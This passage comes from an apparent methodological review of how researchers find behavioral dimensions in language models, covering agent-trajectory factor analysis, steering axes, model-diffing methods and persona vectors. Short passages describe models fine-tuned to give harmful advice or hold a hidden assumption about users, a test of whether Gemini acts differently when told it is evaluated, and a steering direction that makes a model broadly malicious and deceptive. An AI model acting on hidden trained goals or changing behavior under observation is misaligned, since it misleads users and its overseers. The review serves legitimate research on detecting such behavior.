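Here y is the feature's value in one trajectory, μ the overall level, α the effect of the task type, β the effect of the harness, γ the effect of the model and e everything else. They subtracted α and β from every value, but not γ. The equation still needs γ because without it, if one wordy model accounted for most runs in a harness, the calculation would attribute the wordiness to the harness and remove it from the model's score. They also dropped harnesses that only one model had used, because there the effects of model and harness can't be separated.

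The adjustment assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. But a "plan" field might make one model state plans much more often and hardly affect another that states plans anyway. That difference would remain in the adjusted scores, and the models did not all run in the same harnesses.

### Three filters and the false traits they exclude

The stability filter excludes features that don't reflect a model's consistent behavior. For example, a model that apologizes 60 times in one run that went badly and never in any other would look apologetic on average. For each model and task type, Zhao and colleagues split the trajectories randomly into halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and corrected the correlation r for the halved sample with 2r/(1 + r). The threshold for the corrected value was 0.7, which corresponds to an uncorrected r of about 0.54, and 179 of the 318 features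 passed.

A model may also write "please" more often than other models in customer service but not when it repairs code, so the habit is specific to one job. The consistency filter compares the models' averages for each pair of task types. Zhao and colleagues set its threshold at 0.3 because people's behavior in different situations rarely correlates more strongly than that. The filter left 118 features.

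Finally, every agent might begin by reading files. Such a habit is stable and consistent but doesn't distinguish any model from the others. The last filter uses the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²(between models) / [σ²(between models) + σ²(within models)]

and requires at least 0.10, which left 79 features. They include 48 of the 107 language features (45 percent) but only 31 of the 211 action features (15 percent). Models seem to differ more reliably in how they write than in what they do, although errors in labeling the actions would also make action features less stable.

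The filters select features that distinguish models from one another, so any factors extracted from those features will tend to distinguish models too. The large number of features that passed the filters is better evidence for lasting traits.

### The six factors

The table lists each factor with example models at both ends. The percentages for Planful and Deliberate are shares of the variance in action features, and the other four are shares of the variance in language features. The last two columns are correlations across models.

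| Factor | Variance | High scorers | Low scorers | Release date | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43% | State their next move at almost every step (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3) | Act without a stated plan, or plan once at the start (GPT-5.1, o3) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Deliberate | 35% | Analyze what they have just seen before acting (Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B) | Go from one tool call to the next (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano) | −0.24 | 0.06 |
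| Talkative | 28% | Write full sentences (GPT-4o, Llama 3 models) | Write terse notes full of numbers and long terms (GPT-5 Codex models) | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Responsible | 19% | Write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o) | Write "I" and words of certainty (Qwen3.6 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | −0.68 | −0.31 |
| Energetic | 17% | Cheerfully narrate their own checking (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GLM-4.6) | Write flat, qualified description (GPT-5.6, Kimi K3) | −0.53 | −0.20 |
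| Absolutist | 7% | Write "not", "never" and "always" (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2) | Most models are near the average | −0.06 | −0.11 |

Newer models state more plans and use less social and cheerful language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven execution, and they conclude that planfulness directly aids success. The correlation doesn't establish this, because newer models may state more plans but succeed more often for other reasons. A better test would compare runs of one model on the same task with and without stated plans.

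The leave-one-task-out check supports the two action factors most strongly, since both reappeared in all twelve reruns. The number of language factors ranged from three to six, and was four in half of the reruns. The Absolutist factor had no counterpart when Zhao and colleagues left out dialogue tasks.

The check is weaker than it looks because 14,296 of the 27,803 trajectories come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line. Zhao and colleagues spread its tasks over six types, including science and security, so a rerun without security tasks still contains most of Terminal-Bench. Leaving out a whole benchmark, or one developer's models as Contreras did, would be a harder test.

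The published scores allow another check because they list both "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". These are almost certainly the same model, since Anthropic's undated names normally point to a dated version. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors and by 3.0 on Absolutist. If scores followed a bell curve, two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1 on average. One pair is little evidence, but together with the unstable reruns it suggests that Absolutist is not a lasting trait of models.

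Correlations between the six factors and the models' self-reported Big Five scores averaged 0.11 in absolute size. The p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score, and unrelated measures would average 0.10 in a sample that size. The evidence on any single pair is weaker. For Energetic and extraversion, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the correlation typical of people.

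### Where the action categories came from

Zhao and colleagues named their six factors after computing them from the trajectories, but the groups of actions already had names such as "planning" and "reasoning". Their claim that they named the structure only after computing it is therefore true only of the factors.

The groups come from Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy that Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Several researchers worked on both studies. Gao and colleagues started from CoALA, a framework that applies ideas from cognitive science to language agents. They revised its categories using 565 sentences from 20 research papers that describe what agents do, so the taxonomy reflects what researchers have chosen to say about agents. It has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories.

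Two people who applied the taxonomy to 20 sentences from papers agreed well on the ten actions (kappa = 0.87), but real trajectories are messier. In Zhao and colleagues' check of 56 steps, GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the human annotator marked planning in 11 and reasoning in 8. The annotator also marked 13 steps that used the agent's memory, such as a to-do list, and the model marked none.

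A different vocabulary would have given different factors. The developers of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, had earlier sorted its frequent commands into stages such as reproducing a bug, locating it, editing the code and submitting the result. A factor analysis using those categories could not produce the Planful factor, but it might separate models that reproduce a bug first from models that start editing immediately.

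The level of detail in the features also affects which factors can be found. Gao and colleagues noticed that SWE-agent sometimes recognized that it couldn't test a repair and submitted it anyway, in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. Zhao and colleagues used only the ten broad groups, so submitting untested work had no feature of its own and could not become a factor.

### Planful and Deliberate may be mostly one axis

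Nineteen of the 31 action features measure how often an agent plans or reasons at some point in a run. Many of them are bound to rise and fall together. Suppose one model states a plan in 60 percent of its steps and another in 20 percent, both at random. A plan would then follow any given action, such as an evaluation, a decision or a reflection, 60 percent of the time in the first model and 20 percent in the second. Six such features would form a factor even though neither model has any pattern in the order of its actions.

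Most of the features that could have revealed such patterns failed the filters, including all 45 that measure whether two actions share a step more often than chance and all 20 that measure whether an action tends to come early or late. The differences that survived are largely in how often models plan and reason in writing.

Planning and reasoning also go together across models. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.74 between their shares of the labels, and each of the 31 features has the same sign on Planful as on Deliberate. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees fits the data equally well, and one axis then accounts for about 70 percent of the variance and the other for 8 or 9 percent. The larger axis, which varimax splits into Planful and Deliberate, runs from agents that comment on their work at every step to agents that mostly just act.

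How much an agent appears to comment also depends on what the record contains. Zhao and colleagues included a model's reasoning wherever they had it, but OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models. These models could plan at length without the plans appearing in the record, so a low Planful score doesn't show that a model plans little. Hidden reasoning may explain why 15 of the 18 OpenAI models score below zero on Planful, but GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning and still scores −1.10.

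### What "Responsible" measures

LIWC-22, the dictionary used to compute the language features, also shapes the factors because it can count one word in several categories. "We", for example, counts as a pronoun, a social reference and a word of affiliation, so those three categories will correlate in any text that uses "we" often.

Clout has the highest loading on Responsible, at 0.92. LIWC calculates this score from other categories and defines it as the relative social status, confidence or leadership that people display in their language. The next highest loadings are for social references, politeness, affiliation and "we". A researcher who followed LIWC's definition might have called the factor "leadership". Nothing in the factor measures whether an agent keeps commitments or considers consequences, so choosing an agent for a risky job by its Responsible score would mostly select for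 language such as "we" and "please".

LIWC's guide also cautions that the psychological meaning of pronouns is less clear than their frequency. The caution was about people, and it applies even more to a model trained to sound cooperative.

Two older models, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, score 4.33 and 3.23 and together contribute about 37 percent of the variance in the scores. The strong correlation with release date may depend heavily on them. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores only 1.67, so models with the same product name can differ a great deal.

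Zhao and colleagues analyzed actions and language separately, so they could not find a factor that combines them. But across the 78 entries in the published scores, Deliberate and Talkative correlate at about 0.6. The six most talkative models, all from 2024, each score above 1.4 on Deliberate. A joint analysis might have found a single factor for models that write out their analysis in full sentences.

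### What the records can still establish

Act-ONOMY's ready-made categories limited which differences between models could appear. The records showed that planning and reasoning separate models better than retrieving information or evaluating results, which the categories alone do not imply.

Some of the differences between models are therefore real, though their names are doubtful. Models vary in how much they comment on their work, how often they address the reader, and how cheerfully they narrate their checking, and these habits carry over between types of task. It is less certain that planning and analysis are separate traits, because that distinction depends on the labels and the rotation. An analysis with features from another source, such as the commands, would show whether the distinction holds.

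### Choices in written situations

The published trajectories come from tasks that benchmark designers chose, and few of these test whether an agent would flatter someone for a favor or give in to a pushy friend. Liu and colleagues created situations that do. Their 20 behavioral patterns come from five human inventories that cover conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance, honesty-humility and impulsiveness. Each pattern has 160 situations, with 40 in each of four settings: choosing for oneself, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task.

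In one situation for the Organization pattern, thirty spice jars lie jumbled in a cabinet. The model can leave them and rummage when it cooks, or throw out the duplicates and arrange the rest alphabetically. In a task version, the model receives raw notes from a meeting about a computer failure. It chooses whether to keep them in their original order or sort them into labeled sections, then writes the document. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the situations, with instructions to make both options reasonable and neither obviously better.

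Liu and colleagues argue that human personality frameworks may not fit models, and say that they use the human facets only to cover a wide range of situations. Claude started from a questionnaire item for some situations and invented the setting freely for others. But the facets also defined the two options in each situation. Every Organization situation, whatever its setting, contrasts imposing order with leaving things loose.

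The order of the options is also a problem, because option A is always the riskier or looser choice and option B the more controlled one. Seven models chose A 21 percent of the time on average, which could reflect caution, a preference for whichever option comes second, or both.

This also weakens the evidence that the models have distinctive profiles. Liu and colleagues score seven patterns, including Organization and Sincerity, by the share of B answers, and the other 13, including Financial Risk, by the share of A answers. A model that picked B with a probability of 79 percent in every situation would score around 79 on the seven patterns and around 21 on the rest. If we split its answers into random halves of 20 per pattern, as Liu and colleagues did, the two profiles would correlate at about 0.90, only slightly below the reported average of 0.93. Swapping the options in half of the situations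 would reveal any preference for position, and subtracting each model's general tendency toward control would show how much of its profile is specific to particular patterns.

### Moving the choices from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also looked for a direction inside the model that corresponds to each pattern, and they call this direction a Behavioral Mode Axis. They took 40 separate open-ended situations and wrote a short motive for each of the two ways of acting. They ran both motives through the model and averaged the differences between the resulting activations. Unlike a factor, such an axis is the contrast between two descriptions the researchers wrote in advance.

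They then steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations in new situations. Across seven open models, steering in one direction raised the share of risky choices from 21 to 83 percent, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 10 percent.

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's choices, so Liu and colleagues ran controls in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between pushing in opposite directions.

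| Direction added to the model | Difference in risky choices |
|---|---|
| The pattern's own axis | 77.9 |
| Another pattern's axis, the most similar one | 63.0 |
| Another pattern's axis, of middling similarity | 28.0 |
| Another pattern's axis, almost perpendicular | 42.8 |
| A random direction of the same size | 9.1 |

The random directions had little effect, so the axes carry information about behavior. But they are not specific to their patterns, because even an axis almost perpendicular to the pattern's own axis moved choices by 42.8 points.

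Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that different motives can lead to the same choice. In one example, the model decides whether to collect scattered recipes in one place. With the Organization axis, it leaves them scattered because cooking doesn't need so much structure, while with the Sensation Seeking axis it does so because it enjoys searching for them. This explanation is plausible because the axes should point in similar directions if a general push toward the loose option were behind all the effects, and most don't (the median absolute cosine between them is 0.13). Still, a score that counts only A and B can't distinguish the two motives.

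The angles between the axes offer some bottom-up evidence, because the researchers didn't set them directly. The axes for Organization and Productiveness have a cosine of only 0.03, although both traits are facets of conscientiousness in people. The cosine is 0.54 for Sincerity and Social Acceptance, which come from different inventories. Liu and colleagues note that both of these traits involve adjusting what one says to win someone's regard, and conclude that the axes reflect the mechanism behind a behavior rather than the way human inventories group traits.

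The writing instructions may have produced part of this pattern. To keep the facets distinct, Liu and colleagues told Claude what each one did not cover. The instructions for Organization ruled out a contrast between effort and no effort, which is the core of Productiveness. The Organization and Productiveness axes may be nearly perpendicular because the text used to build them left out what the two facets share.

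### What each kind of evidence misses

Records of real work show what an agent does, while written situations mostly measure the choice it states. Even when Liu and colleagues' models carried out a task, the profile score counted only the letter they chose. In the meeting notes example, the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B sorted the notes into sections as promised but also invented a message to merchants at 14:10, which did not affect its score.

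Written situations have much better coverage, because every model faces the same ones and researchers can include temptations that rarely come up in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues had to drop 49 of 129 models that had runs in only one type of task, and relied on statistical adjustment to compare the rest. If none of their factors involves honesty, that may be because few tasks gave an agent anything to gain by lying. Liu and colleagues can measure sincerity in every model, but they decided beforehand to measure it, so their scores don't show whether it is one of the main ways in which models differ.

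A study could combine records of agents at work with set situations by giving every model the same broad set of tasks in the same harness and letting it act freely. Researchers could then take features from what the models did, without writing two options in advance. Every model would have data for every task, so the comparison would not depend on an adjustment for harnesses that some models never used.

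## Comparing two models' answers to the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, different tasks can't explain why their answers differ, so the researcher doesn't need the adjustments that Zhao and colleagues made to published agent records. The researcher usually collects both models' answers to each prompt, has a language model describe how the answers differ, and tests each description on new pairs of answers. The categories come from the language model that describes the differences and the instructions it receives, rather than from a questionnaire or list of traits written beforehand.

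### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses an early form of this design. Its axes, called vibes, are differences that people can perceive between texts. Each axis has a description of its low and high ends, such as "formal" (low) and "friendly" (high).

In each round, GPT-4o usually reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes axes. It then merges those with similar meanings until about ten remain. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, compare every pair of answers on every axis. A pair scores 1 if model A is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are level or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order becomes 0. The separation of an axis is its average score ν over n pairs:

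s = (1/n) Σνᵢ

If model A scores higher than model B on an axis in 40 percent of pairs, lower in 25 percent and equal in the rest, the axis's separation, s, is 0.15. Dunlap and colleagues drop an axis if the judges' agreement (kappa) is below 0.2 or the absolute value of s is below 0.05. They then fit a regression that uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o examines the pairs that the regression got wrong and looks for differences that the existing axes don't cover. After three to five rounds, new axes hardly improve the prediction.

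The kappa threshold is meant to ensure that an axis is well defined, but it measures agreement between two language models. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, LLM judges agreed with each other on single dimensions 91.7 percent of the time, leaving out ties. They agreed with people 58.9 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 58.0 percent of the time. Two LLM judges may therefore apply an axis consistently even though users would not.

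### Discovered axes against a preset list

For their main test, Dunlap and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They compared Llama-3-70B's answers with the pooled answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Its answers used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often, a difference that is easy to confirm without a judge.

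On 839 new pairs, ten discovered axes predicted which model wrote which answer with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for a preset list of ten and 50 percent for guessing. The lead over the preset list is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The lead was smaller when the researchers ran the method separately on science and technical prompts (about 69 versus 66 percent) and on writing prompts (77 versus 75 percent). Those test sets had 347 and 277 pairs, too few to distinguish such small leads from chance.

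According to the abstract, VibeCheck also predicts users' preferences with 61 percent accuracy. In the results table, however, the preset list scored 61.1 percent, while VibeCheck scored 60.0 percent after one round and about 59 percent after three. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the two lists are indistinguishable in accuracy, and neither is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

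GPT-4o wrote the preset list before seeing any answers, when asked for common ways in which two models' outputs differ. The comparison therefore measures how much GPT-4o gains from reading the answers, not whether discovered axes beat those of psychologists. Both lists contain humor and formality, but only the discovered list includes bold type, other formatting, personal pronouns, comments on ethics and admissions of uncertainty. Dunlap and colleagues also selected the ten discovered axes for how well they identified the model but did not select the preset axes this way, which gave the discovered axes another advantage.

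High accuracy at identifying a model doesn't mean the axes matter to users. On math problems, five axes distinguished GPT-4o from Llama 405B with 97 percent accuracy, largely because Llama put its steps under headings. The same axes predicted which answer LLM judges would prefer with 73 percent accuracy. Always guessing GPT-4o would have been more accurate, because the judges preferred it about 76 percent of the time.

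To check VibeCheck against human discovery, Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier study in which 200 people had compared answers by GPT-3.5 and by human writers. VibeCheck found most of the differences those people had found, such as GPT-3.5's formality and length. It missed two:

- GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts.
- GPT-3.5 keeps strictly to the question, while human writers wander to other topics.

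Dunlap and colleagues blame the proposing model, since both differences involve weaknesses of GPT models themselves. This is plausible for invented facts, because a model that can't recognize errors won't detect that another model makes more of them, and one of their judges accepted Llama's wrong answer about which way a parabola opens. It is less clear that VibeCheck missed the other difference, because one of its ten axes runs from "focuses strictly on the topic" to adding irrelevant context. The researchers matched more loosely elsewhere, pairing "emphasizes seeking professional help" with the human finding that GPT-3.5 shows less bias and harmful content.

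### Differences found through a reader model

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a large fixed set of features instead of asking a model what it notices. They feed each answer to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be one of the models under comparison. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits a model's activations into many mostly inactive features, turns the reader's activations x into features a:

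a = σ(Wx + b)

Training adjusts W and b so that a few active features are enough to reconstruct x. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as slang or an offer of help. The SAE in this study has 65,536 features. For each feature, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of each model's answers in which the feature is active, and subtract one share from the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new label for each of the 200 features with the largest differences, based on ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't. It then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checks every answer against each hypothesis.

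The features come from training on text rather than from a list of traits, so they are more bottom-up than the dictionary categories in the agent study. But people still influenced which features were available. The SAE was trained on one collection of chatbot conversations, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 features. They suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, removed many harmful features. If so, the method is weakest at finding the differences that matter most for safety.

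Jiang and colleagues compared each of three recent models with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next, which can read images, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from, and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,000 coding problems with and without a line saying that it was being evaluated or deployed. The table shows some of the differences that the judge confirmed. In the first three rows, the gap is between the recent model and whichever of the nine others showed the behavior most.

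| Model | More often than the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context | 45.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with eager agreement, such as "Of course!" | 50.9 |
| LLaVA-Next | Sounds dismissive or sarcastic | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is being evaluated | Analyzes the problem step by step | 22.3 |
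| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is deployed | Breaks the problem into steps | 18.2 |

In the last two rows, the line about evaluation and the line about deployment had similar effects on Gemini, so the cause may be the presence of any such line. The evaluation result alone is not enough to conclude that Gemini works more carefully when it expects a test.

Jiang and colleagues also built two baselines in which a language model lists differences for each prompt and then summarizes or clusters them. The table shows how many million tokens (pieces of words) each method processed.

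| Comparison | SAE | LLM, summarizing | LLM, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest with many models because the reader processes each answer once, whereas the baselines reread the answers for every comparison. With many models, more of the SAE's hypotheses also held up than the baselines', and together they covered more of what was distinctive about the target. With two models, the SAE's hypotheses held up about as often as the baselines', and their coverage was similar or slightly worse. The summarizing baseline also reported that LLaVA-Next reasons badly and makes factual errors more often than Vicuna, and the SAE's confirmed differences included neither.

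### Separating frequency from accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the LLM-based and SAE approaches in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. In their LLM-based method, which follows VibeCheck, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini turns each group into a hypothesis. They also changed the SAE method so that the reader model sees the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

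An LLM judge then applies each hypothesis to answers to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the hypothesis favors. For each pair i, its verdict J is 1 if the behavior is stronger in the expected model, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if it is absent or equal. Kempf and colleagues define

frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

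Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears in 10 percent of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55 percent of the time. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behavior needs to tell the two apart.

Three language models also rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is, on a scale from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about punctuation gets a low abstraction rating, and one about how a model handles uncertainty gets a high one.

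### Three tests

In two of the tests, Kempf and colleagues knew which difference to look for. One test used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful advice more generally. The other used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third test compared the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose differences were unknown. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

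| Model | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LLM | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Qwen | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen | Answers are much shorter | LLM | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Gemma | Makes up information | LLM | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.00 |
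| Gemini preview | Uses tables | LLM | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | LLM | 70.0% | 87.4% | 1.00 |

Both methods detected Qwen's harmful advice. The 100 percent accuracy is based on 17 of the 500 pairs, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80 percent. The combined score would have ranked shorter answers (0.73) far above harmful advice (0.03). The answers did get shorter, averaging 496 tokens before training and 68 after.

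The interest ratings are less convincing. The two statements about harmful advice describe much the same behavior, yet one scores 2.67 and the other 4.33. The raters saw only the wording and were told to assume every hypothesis was true, so a more elaborate description can earn a higher rating.

Neither method found Gemma's hidden assumption that users are female. Both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model makes the assumption when someone asks, "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to reveal it. They collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from the trained model and the original. Fewer than 7 percent of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 suitable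 prompts gave the same result. Because the difference almost never appeared in these answers, a better proposer would not have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internal activations might have revealed it.

For Gemini, the researchers could check the result without a judge by searching the text. Tables appeared in 0.7 percent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 percent of the preview's, and equations appeared in 5.2 and 11.1 percent, respectively. The 11.4 percent frequency for the table hypothesis is close to the direct count. Other differences between the two versions were harder to identify. The LLM-based hypotheses averaged 63 percent accuracy and the SAE's averaged 72 percent, while both methods averaged more than 87 percent on the two specially trained models.

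The methods were about equally accurate, but the LLM-based hypotheses were more abstract. The LLM-based method found that the Gemini preview "uses tables", while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, summarizes the comparison similarly and adds that apparent differences found in activations can also be false positives. The results also fit those of Jiang and colleagues, whose SAE had its clearest advantage when many models were compared. For comparing two models, a language model that reads both answers is probably good enough.

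### How many proposed differences are real

A model asked to propose differences between two sets of answers can always produce some, even if both sets came from the same model. VibeCheck's separation threshold offers limited protection against this. If two models did not differ on an axis and the judges called half the pairs ties, the axis would still have roughly a one in five chance of exceeding the 0.05 threshold on the 346 science and technical pairs that Dunlap and colleagues used to select axes. Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as confirmed if the gap between the models exceeds one percentage point. For a behavior found in 5 percent of 1,000 answers, chance alone often produces a gap that large.

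Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. They looked for patterns in single models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Five methods that relied on a language model's judgment, without statistical tests, had false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. Testing each finding on new answers brought the rate down to around the target of 0.1 but lost 36 percent of the true discoveries, partly because the tests used half of the available prompts. VibeCheck and the method of Kempf and colleagues check their proposals on further answers, so their false discovery rates are probably lower than those of the five methods without tests, but neither study measured them.

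Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built such tests into the comparison of two models. They sort prompts into groups by subject or trait, and a language model proposes one hypothesis per group from about 20 pairs of answers. A second model then sees single answers from new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the hypothesis. A statistical test gives a p-value for whether the scores separate the two models. To limit false discoveries, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It puts the m p-values in ascending order, finds the largest k for which

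p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and accepts the first k hypotheses. With q = 0.05 and 135 hypotheses, a lone finding needs a p-value below 0.0004, but if 100 pass together, the limit for the last is 0.037.

When the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, the method recovered each persona in all four runs. This was an easy test, because the instruction changed nearly every answer. Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning was a more realistic change, and about 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. With a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 passed on the same prompts, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences when there is little to find.

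A hypothesis can pass the test even if only part of it is true. For example, one accepted hypothesis about the reasoning-trained model mentions step-by-step analysis, ethical limits and transparency. If step-by-step analysis alone were enough to identify the model, the whole hypothesis would pass. Pope and colleagues use another model to break such hypotheses into themes, but they don't test the themes separately, so an accepted hypothesis may combine several axes.

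### What the prompts and instructions leave out

The prompts determine which differences can appear. The model trained to forget Harry Potter looked unchanged on personality prompts. But on prompts that ask for facts about people and other subjects, its answers were vaguer and less accurate, and about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed. A finding of no difference therefore applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Choosing prompts to reveal a suspected difference, as Kempf and colleagues suggest for the gender assumption, makes the search more sensitive but also more top-down.

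The proposer's instructions also exclude some differences. VibeCheck prompts it for axes that are "easily interpretable by humans", and Jiang and colleagues ask for the most "significant, interesting" differences. A strong pattern with no obvious description therefore won't be reported, although these requests are reasonable if the goal is to help someone choose a model. Kempf and colleagues also tried selecting differences without judging whether they were interesting, by finding the points in an answer where two models' predictions of the next word diverge most. This mainly turned up formatting habits, such as whether a model puts one or two dollar signs around a formula.

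VibeCheck's instructions for merging axes are a bigger problem for finding dimensions. For example, they say to combine "emotional tone" and "empathy" because both concern emotional content. Like ValueLex's regrouping, this merges axes by meaning alone, before any judge has scored an answer. If empathetic models did not use the most emotional language, VibeCheck could not detect it.

### Why pairwise differences are not yet dimensions

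Comparing two models can't show which features vary together across models, because any two features that differ between them correlate perfectly, at either 1 or −1. Llama-3-70B was funnier than its rivals and used more bold type, but the comparison can't show whether funnier models usually use more bold type. Correlating the judges' scores across prompts wouldn't show this either, because answers may differ along dimensions that don't distinguish models.

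Comparing every pair of 80 models would take 3,160 comparisons, and each would produce a separate list of axes with different wording. A researcher could instead pool the axes proposed in a few comparisons, score every model on all of them against one reference model, and run a factor analysis on the scores. The scoring would take only 79 comparisons.

The SAE method is more direct because it already gives every model a frequency for every feature. Jiang and colleagues have used these frequencies mainly to find what is unusual about one model. They subtract the highest frequency among the other models from that model's own, so a habit that five of ten models share equally would show no gap for any of them, even though it divides the group in half. They also compared five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and found that answers increasingly discussed trade-offs and, from GPT-4.1 on,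 offered personalized follow-ups. We can't tell from five models in order of release whether these habits belong to the same dimension, because any two habits that grow over time will correlate.

A table of 80 models by 61,521 features would be a better start, but it would have nearly 1.9 billion pairs of features. Even if all the features were unrelated, several hundred thousand pairs would have correlations above 0.4 or below -0.4 by chance. The researcher would need to discard unstable features first, as Zhao and colleagues did, and then check that the remaining factors reappear in models left out of the analysis.

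## Directions inside the model

Most of the evidence so far is text that models wrote, which may not reveal tendencies such as the hidden assumption about users in Kempf and colleagues' Gemma model. Anyone can record the activations of an open model, so researchers have also looked for behavioral dimensions in them.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers, its activations, which the layer updates and passes on. In Qwen 2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, so it marks a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction in that space is one particular way for all the numbers to change together. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain the usual working assumption, which is that properties the model makes use of correspond to directions. The projection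 of the activations h on a direction v,

h · v / |v|

measures how far along the direction a token lies. It is a weighted sum of activations, just as a component score is a weighted sum of features.

A single direction can affect many behaviors. Researchers who trained a model only to write insecure code found that it also began to express anti-human views and give deceptive advice. Beckmann and Butlin report that later studies traced such changes to shifts along a few directions. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations made the model broadly malicious, and subtracting the direction suppressed the malice. A behavioral dimension should also affect many behaviors, so it makes sense to look for dimensions among such directions.

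### Directions built from a named contrast

The simplest way to get a direction is top-down. The researcher names a trait, has the model answer questions under instructions to show it and under instructions to avoid it, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

v = mean(h when the trait is shown) − mean(h when it is avoided)

The result is called a persona vector. Liu and colleagues built their Behavioral Mode Axes in much the same way.

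Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, took 53 traits from research on therapy, personality, teaching and AI agents, and tried to extract a vector for each in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They added increasing multiples of each vector to the activations and had an LLM judge score the trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from the strongest steering, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. In Qwen, 16 of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, were steerable.

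Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering affects traits that depart from a model's defaults, not the default traits themselves. The scale explains part of this, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. Steering away from the default traits would be a better test.

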